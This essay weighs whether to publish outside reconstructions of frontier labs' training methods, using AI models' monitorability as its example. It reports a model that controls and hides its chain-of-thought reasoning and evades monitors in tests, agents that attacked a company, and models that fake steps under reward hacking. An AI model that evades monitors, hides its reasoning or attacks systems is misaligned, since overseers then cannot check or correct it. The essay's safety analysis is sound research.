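In *GPT-6 Astra, looped transformers, and hidden reasoning* (2026), Raschka called the leaked report a rumour but thought it "highly likely" that Astra uses some form of looping. He based this on the report itself, promising research results, and a remark by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka acknowledged that an ordinary model with up to twice as many layers as GPT-4 would also fit that remark. The research makes looping plausible but doesn't show that OpenAI used it, so the leaked report is still the main evidence.

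Raschka doubted that looping explained much of Astra's ability and gave more credit to better training recipes and data. Kahn mentions studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less compute. Raschka describes a stricter comparison, in which researchers gave both kinds of model about the same compute per token, total size and memory use. They estimated that looping cut the training compute needed for a given result by 6.8% to 18%. That saving would be useful to a lab, but it is far too small to account for a new generation of model.

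OpenAI has come close to confirming the report. According to Kahn, Pachocki and several colleagues complained that the report had caused undue alarm, and said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki promised more details later, but these statements don't give the number of layers in Astra or how many times it repeats them. The comparison with GPT-4 is also hard to interpret because OpenAI never published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders need an unofficial reconstruction of GPT-4 to put a number on OpenAI's assurance about Astra. If GPT-4 had 120 layers, as Patel and Wong reported, each token passes through at most about 240 layers in Astra.

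### How depth limits hidden reasoning

An ordinary transformer has to write a token and start again at its first layer to build further on a result from its last layer, so long reasoning has to pass through text that people can read. A looped transformer can run layers again before writing a token, so it can do more of its reasoning outside that text.

Researchers at Google DeepMind use the term opaque serial depth for the longest chain of computation that a model can complete without passing through something readable. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, from an AI safety research organisation, gives a rough formula for an ordinary transformer:

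$$D \approx L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 h \rceil + \lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 17\big)$$

$L$ is the number of layers, $h$ the width of the network and $n$ the number of tokens in the text it is reading. The half-brackets mean rounding up. A model with 100 layers and a width of 8,192, reading 131,072 tokens, has a depth of about

$$100 \times (4 \times 13 + 17 + 17) = 8{,}600$$

A looped transformer multiplies the depth of its repeated layers by the number of loops. Fifty such layers run twice have a depth of 8,600, the same as the ordinary model, so the looped model could do no more hidden sequential reasoning. Run 32 times, the same layers have a depth of 137,600. By Redwood's count, no open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000.

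A safety researcher would therefore learn little from knowing only that Astra loops. Pachocki's remark about depth is more useful, but it describes only OpenAI's models at the time he wrote. Raschka discusses one research model whose operator can choose 8, 32 or 64 loops without retraining it. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI could increase the number of loops in Astra the same way. This is one reason Redwood cares most about the maximum depth a developer uses in practice.

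Redwood's measure ignores much of what happens in later training, so two models of equal depth can differ in how honestly they write down their reasoning. It also assigns DeepSeek-V4-Pro a high depth, which Redwood regards as a flaw in the definition because the extra steps involve very little computation.

### Why Astra is harder to monitor

Whatever its architecture, Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information there. In the system card, OpenAI calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI cautions that its findings about evading monitors come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade them.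 In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

The reason Astra became harder to monitor matters because each possible cause has a different remedy. If looping is the cause, OpenAI could use fewer loops. If training put pressure on the chain of thought, OpenAI could correct the training. But if monitorability falls because models get smarter, every leading lab will have the same problem and need other ways to monitor its models.

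OpenAI's staff favour the last explanation. Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher there, attributed the drop to a jump in intelligence, not to architecture or direct pressure on the chain of thought. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring was "progressively diminishing" for three reasons: models now mix reasoning with messages and tool use, which developers have to supervise; they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning; and improved pretraining makes them much smarter without any written reasoning.

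*Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay on LessWrong, disputes that capability gains fully explain the fall in Astra's monitorability, which was larger than earlier trends would suggest. The UK's AI Security Institute also estimated from tests that, without a chain of thought, Astra could do tasks that take people about 30 minutes. The essay's author would have expected five to nine minutes based on Astra's general ability. Part of the gap may be an error, because Astra might have seen the test questions in training. Redwood considers the cause unclear but finds the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

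Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of doing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Claude Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.1 succeeded 20% of the time, its odds would be one to four, and Astra would succeed about 68% of the time. Greater size, better training or looping could each explain the difference.

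Raschka was less worried. He compared Sol with Luna, a smaller model in the same series that uses 80% more tokens to perform about as well, and observed that nobody seems to find Sol much less interpretable for using fewer tokens. But the comparison doesn't show that short reasoning is harmless, because a monitor has less to read whatever made the reasoning shorter.

Researchers could separate the causes by training two models that differ only in looping, matching them for ability, and comparing how easily a monitor detects misbehaviour in each. OpenAI could do this at full scale, and academics could do it with small models. A credible report that a leading lab uses looping gives academics a reason to run the experiment. Outsiders would find it harder to study Astra itself, because OpenAI doesn't let the public turn off the model's reasoning.

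The same report could also spread the technique. Several of the experts Kahn interviewed were less worried about Astra than about other labs copying looping and taking it further. Pachocki said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". Looping was already public. Raschka notes that the open-weight model Nanbeige4.2-3B had used it in July, and its developers had published a technical report. But the news drew other developers' attention to looping by suggesting that OpenAI relied on it. It also led Pachocki to disclose a limit on Astra's depth, which safety researchers could then hold OpenAI to.

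### What outsiders could have learned about Anthropic's error

Anthropic's error in training Claude Mythos Preview is a clearer example of training information that safety researchers could use. The error gave the reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. If reward depends on written reasoning, a model can learn to write reasoning that looks good while still planning to misbehave. The chain of thought then gives less reliable warning, even if the model's behaviour seems to have improved.

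Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes this error as one of several. The same fault affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, much smaller error exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning near the end of training. The reasoning of an earlier model, Opus 4, was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether it wanted to avoid this. Redwood concluded that Anthropic's processes weren't reliable enough for the pace of progress the company expected.

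Redwood also argued that the largest error should have been easy to catch. Suppose that someone at Anthropic had examined 100 random examples of what the reward code received. The chance that at least one showed the fault would have been

$$1 - 0.92^{100} \approx 99.98\%$$

The smaller error affected less than 0.01% of samples, so the same check would have had at most about a 1% chance of finding it.

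This analysis rests entirely on Anthropic's own disclosures. Redwood didn't reconstruct the training process. It guessed that the error arose because many teams built training tasks and nobody was responsible for checking them all, but it labelled this as speculation. Redwood also praised Anthropic for reporting the problem and said the company's risk assessment didn't rely much on the chain of thought.

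Outsiders working alone could have noticed at most a symptom of the error. Claude models used to have much more control over their chain of thought than OpenAI's models, so an analyst might have suspected that training had put pressure on the chain of thought. But Astra has since caught up, and OpenAI denies applying any such pressure directly. If models can also develop this control without the error, it is poor evidence of the error. Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning mainly because of other features of their training. No test of the finished model could have revealed the 8% figure, or that the error was confined to computer use, office work and a few science tasks.

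But once Anthropic had disclosed those details, outsiders could test their consequences. One reader of Redwood's article wondered whether Mythos Preview controls its chain of thought better in software engineering than in the affected areas. Anyone with access to the model and its reasoning could look for this difference.

### Christiano's case for sharing information about capabilities

In 2023, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that publishing what AI models can and can't do reduces risk, even if it also attracts investment. He was thinking especially of language model agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. He wanted researchers to share test tasks, results and descriptions of agents' weaknesses, and accepted that this might reveal small improvements in agent design. ARC Evals, a group he advised that later became METR, was then deciding how much to publish about its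 tests of GPT-4 and Claude.

Christiano thought that developers who underestimate their models take too few precautions, and that governments respond mainly to evidence of dangerous capabilities. He thought the people advancing AI fastest already have a good sense of what models can do, so publication mostly informs everyone else. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing are five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration.

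He also argued that some acceleration costs less than it seems, because it uses up easy improvements that would otherwise have come later. If each day of speed-up now gives back $r$ days later, and a later day is worth $v$ times as much for safety work, the net effect in present days is

$$rv - 1$$

Christiano guessed that improving agents gave back half a day for each day lost ($r = 0.5$), and that a day with very powerful AI available to study might be worth twice as much as a day in 2023 ($v = 2$). With those values, the gain and loss cancel out. He remained ambivalent about deliberately speeding up agents.

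Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied in the comments that sharing information about capabilities was probably still good overall, but he disagreed with Christiano's claim that better language model agents are good for safety. Christiano expected agents to work through steps that people can understand and check. Habryka expected labs to get better results by training agents as a whole, with reinforcement learning in complicated environments, and thought such agents would be among the hardest to audit. He also predicted that models would move more of their reasoning out of the written chain of thought.

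Habryka was largely right about training. Reinforcement learning produced o1 and R1, and labs now use it to train agents on long tasks. Christiano was right that written reasoning would remain important, because these models depend on it for their hardest problems. But Astra's results suggest this is changing. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that its next version evades chain-of-thought monitoring even better in some tests.

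Christiano's argument doesn't automatically cover training methods. A legislator can learn from a test result that a model can break into computer networks, which the model's developer probably knew already. The formula a lab uses to compute rewards might save a less advanced developer months, but a legislator would learn almost nothing from it. Suppose that describing a training method improved public understanding a fifth as much as publishing a test result, and sped up other developers four times as much. Christiano's ratio would then fall from between 5 and 10 to between 0.25 and 0.5, and publishing would do more harm than good.

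The idea that speed-ups now give back time later may not apply here either. Christiano expected that effect to be strongest where investment was low, as it was for agents in 2023. Labs now invest heavily in reinforcement learning and are looking hard for easy improvements. If each day of speed-up from a published method gives back only a fifth of a day later, and later days are still worth twice as much, the net loss is 0.6 days.

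Some facts about training, however, are more like test results. If people learn that a lab's reward code could see the chain of thought, regulators and testers have a warning about the model, and rivals gain little they would want to copy.

### The dispute over secret training

Some researchers want labs to stop developing powerful AI in secret. In July 2026, the *AI 2040 transparency plan* proposed "total research transparency", under which the public could immediately see almost all algorithmic secrets, experiments and training runs. The main aim is to help governments and companies make better decisions, but transparency would also make it harder for them to abuse the power that AI gives them.

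*Total research transparency would be nice*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that full visibility would make it much simpler to decide what the rules should be and to enforce them. Its author had just spent months working with several organisations to inform the public about the risk of AI companies losing control of their models. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball making a related point, that society can't deliberate about regulation if even many experts don't know what companies are building.

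Outsiders might also find faults that a developer missed. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* cites the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. An internal research model led the attack, and safety teams at Anthropic or Google DeepMind might have discovered its problems if they had been able to test it. But they would have needed access to the model, not necessarily an account of its training.

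Secrecy also makes the public depend on employees for information, and employees may not be free to talk. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety staff who had been pressing for commitments to preserve monitorability. According to Understanding AI, two of them, Korbak and Mikita Balesni, said their managers had objected to how they communicated with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said that they had mishandled sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising concerns. The researchers deny leaking the news about Astra's architecture. Whoever is right, other employees now have reason to be careful about what they tell outsiders.

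Critics reply that transparency speeds up rivals. A milder proposal, discussed on LessWrong, would have labs publish internal test results and give outside researchers access to unreleased models. One critic in the discussion warned that even this could leak a lot. It could point other developers towards the right research, help them persuade investors, and let them distil the models. The proposal's author replied that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that governments should judge such a rule by its effect on all companies together. The critic suggested that information should ideally flow from reckless companies to careful ones, but not back.

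A rule requiring total research transparency from every lab would at least let careful companies learn from reckless ones, as well as the reverse. A reconstruction exposes only the lab it describes, and if that lab is the most careful, the others gain at its expense. Total transparency would also let people discuss a practice they disliked and agree to ban it. An analyst who publishes a reconstruction today can offer trailing labs the same hints without giving anyone the power to stop them.

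### How much detail each use needs

Many of the safety uses need much less detail than a follower would want.

| Safety question | Detail needed | What a follower could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model reason at length without writing it down? | Its maximum opaque serial depth | That extra depth is worth trying |
| Did training put pressure on the chain of thought? | The share of episodes affected, and in which areas | Some of the task types |
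| Will progress continue at this rate? | Trends in compute, and whether gains came from scale or a single trick | Where to invest |
| Is the developer's safety claim true? | Records or code that an auditor can inspect | Nothing, if the auditor keeps them confidential |
| How might the model cheat? | What the lab rewards, and on which tasks | Much of what it needs to copy the method |

Redwood Research asks companies to report regularly, with outside verification, how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow. A company could calculate its model's depth and publish the result without revealing the design. In a 2025 paper, Pachocki and his co-authors asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes that under the EU's code of practice, companies file such reports with the EU's AI Office. Companies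 can give a regulator more detail than they would publish.

An outside analyst can't verify a model's depth or inspect its training records, but can show why a particular number matters and ask the developer for it without describing how to build the model. Predicting how a model might cheat is harder to do safely in public, because a tester looking for reward hacking and a competitor copying the lab both need to know what the lab rewards.

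## Rules researchers have proposed for holding ideas back

Most of these rules come from safety researchers who worried about publishing their own discoveries. Publishing an outsider's inference about someone else's model is a different case, so it helps to test each rule on an example.

Suppose an independent analyst drafts a blog post about a closed model. She infers that the lab used reinforcement learning on office work, based on the system card, an employee's remark and the tasks the model does unusually well. She thinks a program checked only the finished documents, and that the lab started with short tasks and gradually lengthened them. Published papers already describe every technique she mentions, and she hasn't tested the combination. She hopes to help testers, because a model rewarded only for finished documents may have learned to fake the intermediate steps.

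### Publishing almost nothing

The strictest proposed rule is to stop publishing ideas about AI. Leake (2024), in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, argues that basically all such ideas are potentially exfohazardous, meaning harmful if they spread. Leake reasons that a safe superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) is much harder to build than an unsafe one, and that far more people and money go into making AI capable than into making it safe. Leake also suspects that safety researchers already have more of the ideas they need than capabilities researchers do, so publishing mostly helps the latter.

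Leake proposes publishing a text only if it helps alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend, more than it helps capabilities. The rule applies even when the effect is small, because a slightly harmful text is still harmful. Since writers usually can't tell which a text will help more, Leake advises them to post nothing when in doubt.

Leake argues that repeating a public idea can still do harm, though many writers would defend their work by saying the material is already out there. Hardly anyone pays attention to exactly the ideas that would help them most, so a reminder can matter. Ideas can also be more or less public, and Leake compares a partly public idea to a ship that has 85% sailed, which nobody should help to 87%. Labelling an idea as dangerous doesn't help, because readers learn from the label that the idea is powerful.

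The analyst's post fails this test. Followers would learn from it which of many published techniques a leading lab has chosen, and they would learn the same thing if she rewrote it as a warning about badly designed rewards. She could still publish an argument that the lab's plans for controlling its models won't work, if she could make it without describing the training. Leake encourages writing that persuades capabilities researchers to stop, and in the comments also approved of most research on what goals an AI should have, rather than how to give it those goals.

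Most commenters disagreed with Leake, but some of their best objections don't justify the analyst in publishing. One pointed out that there are more than ten capabilities researchers for every safety researcher. If the two groups are equally talented, capabilities would advance less than 10% faster even if every safety researcher switched to capabilities work, whereas an end to publication might halve the speed of safety work. That is a good defence of safety researchers who publish their own results, but the analyst would be passing on what the lab's capabilities researchers had discovered. Another commenter argued that high-level ideas are worth little and that knowing which ones are correct is what's valuable, but a sound reconstruction supplies some of that knowledge.

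A more general objection does apply to the analyst. People have to think about AI to think well about controlling it, and they think worse when they can't discuss their ideas. Leake wants trusted researchers to share ideas privately but admits that no infrastructure for this exists. In practice the analyst would keep her ideas to herself, so nobody would correct her if she was wrong. Leake later explained that the post was partly meant to make people consider whether to publish, since many do so by default.

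### Conjecture's levels of secrecy

Conjecture published its internal infohazard policy on 29 July 2022, four months after the company was founded. The policy covers only information that could speed up the development of artificial general intelligence, not secrets that would merely embarrass the company. It presumes that code, techniques and theories for training networks faster are hazardous. The same presumption applies to news that Conjecture has used or is interested in a published technique for faster training, because such news draws attention to the technique.

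Conjecture assigns every project one of three levels:

| Level | Who may know | How to tell someone new | How to move it to the next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | People on a written list | Consult the project leader and give every member a chance to object | All members and the coordinator must agree |
| Private | Groups on a written list, such as another safety organisation | Explain the restrictions, then notify colleagues | All members must agree, and so must a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
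| Public | Anyone | Use discretion | Already fully open |

Connor Leahy, the chief executive, is the "infohazard coordinator" and knows about every secret and private project. When a project starts, he and its leader discuss what information it covers, where that information is already written down, and who knows or needs to know it, and then choose a level. Anyone may ask to start a project as secret, and Leahy has to justify a refusal. New work that could conceivably improve capabilities should start as secret by default.

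If a member objects to admitting someone to a secret, Leahy decides. He can also veto someone everyone else accepts, though he is supposed to do so only if he has private information against them. Members may agree in writing to let certain facts about a secret project circulate more widely. Conjecture dismisses anyone who leaks deliberately, including senior managers, but treats accidental leaks differently. If Leahy himself is under suspicion, the next person in the line of succession judges the case.

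Under the policy, staff should avoid moving information from public back to private, because they can't take back what people have already read. They may make a project secret if it turns out to be especially sensitive, but they must take care not to draw attention to it by doing so.

The company gave a simple reason for restricting secrets even among its own staff. If each of $n$ people independently has a probability $q$ of keeping all the secrets, the chance that nobody leaks is

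$$P(\text{no leak}) = q^n$$

Conjecture calculated that 30 people have a 74% chance of keeping a secret if each is 99% reliable, 21% if each is 95% reliable, and only 4% if each is 90% reliable. If five people know the secret and each is 95% reliable, the chance rises to about 77%.

If the analyst worked at Conjecture, her project would probably start as secret. The clues would stay public, but her conclusions would go into a folder that only the people on her list could open. Before publishing, she would need the consent of her whole team, then Leahy, then most of the outside reviewers. The policy's presumption about published techniques covers only Conjecture's own use of them, but the reason for it, that news about which techniques a lab uses attracts attention, applies even more strongly to a frontier lab.

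An independent blogger has no coordinator or access list, but she could still adopt the policy's default of holding a draft back until several people she trusts have agreed to its release. Apart from its list of presumed hazards, the policy wouldn't tell those people how to decide, because it leaves that to the judgement of the coordinator and project leaders. One reader complained that it was a process document, when he wanted a way to tell whether a given idea is hazardous and why.

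### How the policy fared

Readers expected Conjecture's policy to be slow. One, who helped to run another organisation, warned that outside reviewers might take months over something that should take days, and suggested giving them a deadline of about a month. He also thought it was a mistake for only one person to know every secret, because Leahy would have nobody to discuss the company's whole strategy with. Another reader pointed out that the more people know a secret, the harder it is to get them all to agree to relax the secrecy. By Conjecture's own calculation, secrets known to more people are also more likely to leak.

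Conjecture had hoped that other organisations would adopt similar policies. If two organisations have similar rules, their staff can talk more freely because each knows how the other will handle a secret. Many had praised Conjecture's policy, but Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) reported in *Conjecture*, a review of the company's first eight months, that no other organisation had publicly committed to a similar one, and that they knew of only one that had done so privately. Meanwhile, other developers kept releasing more capable models with no sign of slowing down.

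The review doesn't count secret projects or leaks, so outsiders can't tell whether the policy kept anything dangerous from spreading. A reader who had asked for a progress report foresaw this problem, because a detailed report might itself reveal sensitive information. Leahy and colleagues regretted spending too long polishing their research, and decided to publish ordinary results faster while still restricting hazardous ones.

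In 2023, critics of Conjecture argued that its infohazard policy concentrated power in Leahy. They said staff who couldn't see most of the secret work might not know whether the company was adding to the danger from AI, though the critics weren't sure how serious this was in practice. The critics also found it hard to assess Conjecture's new research programme because the policy kept details of it secret. Whenever anyone withholds work for safety reasons, outsiders have to take its quality on trust.

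### Publishing with exceptions at EleutherAI

Leahy previously headed EleutherAI, the collective that tried to replicate GPT-3. Its early members, mostly software engineers and hobbyists, wanted a large language model that the public could use and study. Leahy said the group had delayed some discoveries and withheld others because they were hazardous, although many people assumed it published everything. He also said it would not release a model larger or more capable than any that existed.

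He thought the main danger of large language models came from the knowledge that they were possible and that making them larger reliably improved them. Once OpenAI had shown this, he believed, releasing the weights of a weaker model would help safety researchers more than it hastened dangerous AI. He did not say what EleutherAI had withheld, so outsiders cannot judge whether it withheld the right things. He also conceded that a community working in public has a limited ability to contain information. This was one of his reasons for making secrecy the default at Conjecture, where staff could decide to publish after thinking about it.

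EleutherAI's practice would probably let the analyst publish. Her post describes a model already on sale, so everyone knows such a model is possible, and the lab that built it learns nothing. However, this standard mainly guards against speeding up progress at the frontier. It gives little weight to narrowing the gap between the leader and its followers, which EleutherAI was trying to do by giving the public something like GPT-3.

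### Relying on obscurity

Another permissive rule, which an alignment theorist on LessWrong called the "nobody cares" model, assumes that hardly anyone will act on what a researcher writes. Turning a theory into a working system takes months and usually needs further insights, so engineers sensibly ignore most theories until someone produces an impressive demonstration. Under this rule, theorists can publish freely if they produce no such demonstration, are little known outside the alignment field, and have found nothing that would directly and substantially improve capabilities.

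Obscurity gives a reconstruction less protection than it gives a theory. The analyst has built nothing, but readers can try the lab's product and see how well it works, so the product serves as her demonstration. If she also has a following among engineers, the rule no longer applies to her.

The rule may fail even for theorists when it matters most. One commenter imagined a researcher who publishes many apparently harmless results, then realises that one more would complete something dangerous. He keeps the last result secret, but 95% of the work is already public and somebody else can supply the rest. Alignment researcher Steven Byrnes worried that although engineers who follow fashion may ignore an obscure paper, a pioneer who knows which component is missing will search for it. The theorist accepted this and said he would have to rethink his views.

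### Millidge's four conditions

Beren Millidge, who had worked at Conjecture, at first favoured keeping hazardous ideas secret but changed his mind after seeing how this worked in practice. He now thinks people should call an idea infohazardous only if they have strong empirical evidence that it meets four conditions. He still wouldn't publish a completely new technique that made training a hundred times faster.

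| Millidge's condition | Whether a typical reconstruction meets it |
|---|---|
| The idea advances capabilities substantially, by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference | Unclear. It may help followers, but the analyst has rarely measured the benefit |
| It works on real systems at scale | Partly. The lab's model works, but outsiders can't be sure that this method is the reason |
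| Machine-learning researchers don't already know it | Usually not, because it relies on published techniques, though the lab's use of them may be news |
| It has no implications for safety | Usually not, because it can help testers or forecasters |

The analyst's post clearly fails the last two conditions, so she could publish it under Millidge's rule. A reconstruction would meet all four only if it identified an unpublished way of improving models, had no relevance to safety, and included test results at scale, which few outsiders could afford to produce.

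Millidge differs most from Leake and Conjecture on the third condition, since both of them think that drawing attention to a known technique can be hazardous. They have the stronger argument for reconstructions, because learning that a leading lab relies on the technique is what helps a follower. The fourth condition is also too generous, because an idea with even a slight use in safety work fails it, however much it would help a competitor.

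Millidge makes a stronger case about how secrecy affects the people who practise it, since others can't correct ideas they haven't heard. He often met people who believed they had thought of something extremely dangerous, but when they finally told him the idea, it had been in the literature for years with mixed results. They hadn't searched thoroughly because they saw little point in checking whether an idea was new if they didn't intend to pursue it.

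Secrecy can also bring prestige. A person who claims to have a dangerous idea seems brilliant and responsible, and while the idea stays secret, nobody can show that it is unoriginal or wrong. In organisations, access to secrets becomes a mark of rank. Millidge warned that leaders could abuse secrecy by claiming secret reasons for a bad decision, keeping staff from telling each other about misconduct, or threatening whistleblowers. These are one person's observations, and he doesn't name the organisations or say how often he saw each problem. However, Conjecture's critics also worried about concentrated power.

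If the analyst keeps her post to herself, she may never learn that her main inference is wrong. For example, the writer who guessed that o1 had a "controller" dropped the idea after a reader objected. A few trusted reviewers could provide some criticism, but Millidge expects such groups to get more requests than they can handle. The person who knows the answer also may not belong to one.

His point about prestige largely reverses for an independent analyst, who gains readers, and perhaps paying subscribers, by publishing a reconstruction and gets no credit for one she withholds. She is therefore more likely to underrate the danger of her idea than to exaggerate it.

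### Byrnes on early ideas and on waiting

Byrnes agreed that people can misjudge hazards for years without finding out. He thought Millidge's conditions might have been an improvement where Millidge worked, but he objected to them as a general rule, especially the requirement for evidence that an idea works at scale. He considers the most hazardous AI research to be the work of obscure theoretical neuroscientists whose models do nothing impressive. He argued that a full understanding of the human brain would show people how to build a very powerful AI, and that each piece of that understanding is progress, even if it is useless without the others. Ideally, he would work out the entire route to such an AI, which he admitted is the hard part, tell nobody, and avoid publishing anything that lay on it.

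This objection would matter for the analyst only if she had found signs that a lab was investing in an approach that had not yet produced a good model. Under Millidge's second condition, that news would count as harmless, although it might be the most useful thing a competitor could learn from her.

Byrnes also questioned whether an idea's relevance to safety is enough to justify publishing it. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, which he recommends on a related question, compares technological progress to a tree in which some discoveries are prerequisites for both good and bad technologies. Such a discovery is useful for safety work, but that alone doesn't show whether publishing it now would do more good than harm.

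He suggests asking whether capabilities researchers will discover and publish the idea anyway before AI becomes transformative. If so, a safety researcher can keep quiet, work on something else, and return to the idea once it is public. If the idea turns out to be wrong, nothing is lost.

Byrnes thus recommends silence on the premise that an idea will soon be public anyway, which people usually use to defend publishing. If the premise is true, withholding the idea also does little harm, so a writer still has to compare what safety researchers and competitors would each do with the months gained by publishing early.

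Waiting would have worked well after the release of o1. Someone who had guessed in September 2024 that rewarding correct final answers was enough could have said nothing until DeepSeek published its report in January 2025, and then discussed a method known to work. The main drawback is that safety researchers would have relied on worse guesses for four more months.

However, Byrnes's rule recommends waiting only when someone is likely to publish the method, and a closed lab may never do so. He decides case by case, and says he finds this stressful and never knows whether he has decided correctly. The answer may differ between parts of the analyst's post. While people are still using the model, testers need to know that it might fake its office work, but they can wait much longer to learn how the lab ordered its training tasks.

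## Weighing speed-up against safety value in a single case

A writer who decides case by case whether to publish, as Byrnes does, can use numbers to make the decision. The formula for the expected speed-up has five inputs. Nobody has measured them for a real reconstruction, so the examples here use invented numbers.

### Two invented publications

Suppose that an unknown author posts a guess about how a lab trained its closed model, and that a respected expert publishes working code for the method she thinks the lab used. The expected speed-ups, in months, are

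$$0.3 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 \times 3 \times 0.1 = 0.0018$$

$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 6 \times 0.3 = 0.36$$

| Input (all invented) | Guess | Working code | Times larger for the code | Plausible range for the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is correct | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 0.6 to 0.9 |
| Chance that it is new, if correct | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Chance that the reader uses it | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
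| Months saved | 3 | 6 | 2 | 2 to 12 |
| Share of overall progress | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| Expected speed-up | 1.3 hours | 11 days | 200 | 3.5 hours to 4 months |

Novelty makes the most difference, but if both were equally likely to be new, the expected speed-up from publishing the code would still be 40 times that from publishing the guess. The gap is large because the code has moderately higher values for every input, and the inputs are multiplied together.

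Because the uncertainties also multiply, the answer ranges from a few hours to four months, even though none of the ranges in the last column is very wide. The five inputs are unlikely to all be at the low end unless their errors have a common cause, such as an author who overrates her own work and so exaggerates both its novelty and the time it saves. Cottier's estimate for GPT-3 was also very uncertain, even though he had interviews to draw on.

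The 11 days are also an average of two outcomes. There is a 20% chance that the code is correct, new and used, which would speed up overall progress by 1.8 months, and an 80% chance that it has no effect. Someone who could accept losing 11 days for sure might refuse a 20% chance of losing almost two months.

### The safety gain that would break even

Suppose, pessimistically, that each speed-up brings dangerous AI forward by the full amount, and that 1,000 people are working on safety and lose that much time. To break even, a publication must save them

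$$G = 1{,}000 \times E$$

researcher-months of work, where $E$ is the expected speed-up in months. For the guess, $G$ is 1.8 researcher-months. For the code it is 360, or 30 years of one person's work.

These figures are also averages, and a wrong description saves safety researchers no time. The guess has only a 30% chance of being right, so it has to save six researcher-months when it is right. It could do that by saving thirty testers a week each. The code would have to save 450 researcher-months, which is hard to imagine unless it opened up a line of research that many people pursued.

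Saved labour is a poor measure of a warning's value, because a warning might prevent a disaster without saving anyone time. Suppose instead that each month of lost preparation raises the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Releasing the code then adds 0.036 points. The benefit offsets this if the release has a 1% chance of leading someone to correct a fault that would otherwise have had a 3.6% chance of causing a catastrophe.

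Across the range in the table, the break-even gain for the code runs from about five researcher-months to more than 4,000, so the test settles only the extreme cases. If publishing the code would save safety researchers a few weeks of work, the author should keep it private whichever inputs she believes. If it would save them ten years of work, the answer depends on guesses she cannot check, and she would do better to look for a less risky way to share what she knows.

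### Frontier time and help to followers

A reconstruction most helps developers behind the frontier, so a reader's gain usually doesn't make dangerous AI arrive sooner for everyone. The break-even test assumed that it does.

Suppose the expert's code describes the leading lab's own method, so the leader learns nothing from it. A second frontier lab probably knows most of the method already, so assume a 0.1 chance that the code is new to it and a saving of two months if it is, with the other inputs unchanged. Its expected gain is 0.024 months, or about 18 hours. If that lab has a one-in-three chance of being the first to reach a dangerous capability, publication advances the frontier by about six hours in expectation. The follower still gains 11 days on the leader.

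Adding the two figures would require deciding how the harm of a day off the leader's head start compares with that of a day off the frontier. Even if the first does only a tenth as much harm as the second, the follower's 11 days are equivalent to speeding up the frontier by about 26 hours, over four times the actual frontier speed-up. An author who estimated only the effect on the frontier would miss most of the harm.

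*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) makes a similar distinction between two effects of falling training costs, such as the drop from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021 for training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test. The "access effect" is that more developers can afford a given level of performance, and the "performance effect" is that each developer gets better performance for the same money. If everyone receives an improvement at once, the biggest spenders stay ahead. But a reconstruction of the leader's own method benefits only the other developers.

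Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in the biggest spenders' models, and want governments and developers to use the time before those capabilities spread to prepare defences. For example, a leading lab's model could find security flaws in software before weaker models can exploit them. If this period lasts four months, the average lag of the best open-weight models, 11 days is about 9% of it.

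People who agree on both estimates may still weigh them differently. Bostrom notes that almost 1% of the human population dies each year, so someone who gives priority to people now alive might want AI that could save them to arrive sooner. He also thinks a closer race makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. Those who fear such a monopoly more than an accident might count some help to developers who are behind as a benefit.

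### Who can use the knowledge

A publication can help both people who would cause harm and people who would prevent it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out a framework for judging which effect is stronger.

They were responding to a dispute about GPT-2. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full model because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers often publish the flaws they find. The critics said that attackers would build such a model anyway and that defenders needed to study it.

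Shevlane and Dafoe reply that openness works in computer security for reasons that may not apply elsewhere. Programmers can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to users automatically. By contrast, when a researcher published a method in 2003 for deriving a building's master key from an ordinary key, owners could fully solve the problem only by giving up their master-key systems.

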